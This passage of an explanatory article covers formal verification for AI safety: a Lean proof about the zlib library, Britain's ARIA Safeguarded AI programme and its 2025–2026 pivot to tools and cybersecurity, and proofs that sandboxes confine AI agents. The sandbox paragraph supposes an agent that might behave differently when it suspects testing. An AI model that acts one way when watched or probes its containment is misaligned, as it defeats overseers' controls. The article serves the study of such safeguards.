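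Software falls between these cases. Ammann describes how a team used AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This specification is short and useful, but a program that leaves every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Users also want smaller files and reasonable speed, which would require additions to the specification. As AI takes over the proofs, errors in verified systems will increasingly come from missing requirements or wrong assumptions.

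### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The main funded attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and Ammann succeeded him. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to demonstrate advanced AI working under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains. The organisers hoped these demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

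In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would stop work on specialised AI models. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The revised plan of May 2026, set out in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

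ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is instead funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the projects' aims, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The page also describes an open-source toolkit under development and mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, based on interviews with more than 80 professionals. It names no AI system in use with a quantitative safety guarantee of the kind proposed in 2024. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

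The new focus is more modest, but it suits what formal methods can do. For example, a sandbox is a closed software environment that might let an agent change files in one folder but block its access to the network. Engineers can specify these limits precisely and try to prove that the sandbox enforces them for every possible command. Such a proof does not depend on predicting the agent's behaviour, and it holds whether or not the agent suspects it is being tested. It still assumes that the hardware works as modelled, and it does not cover what happens when a person reads the agent's report and acts on it.
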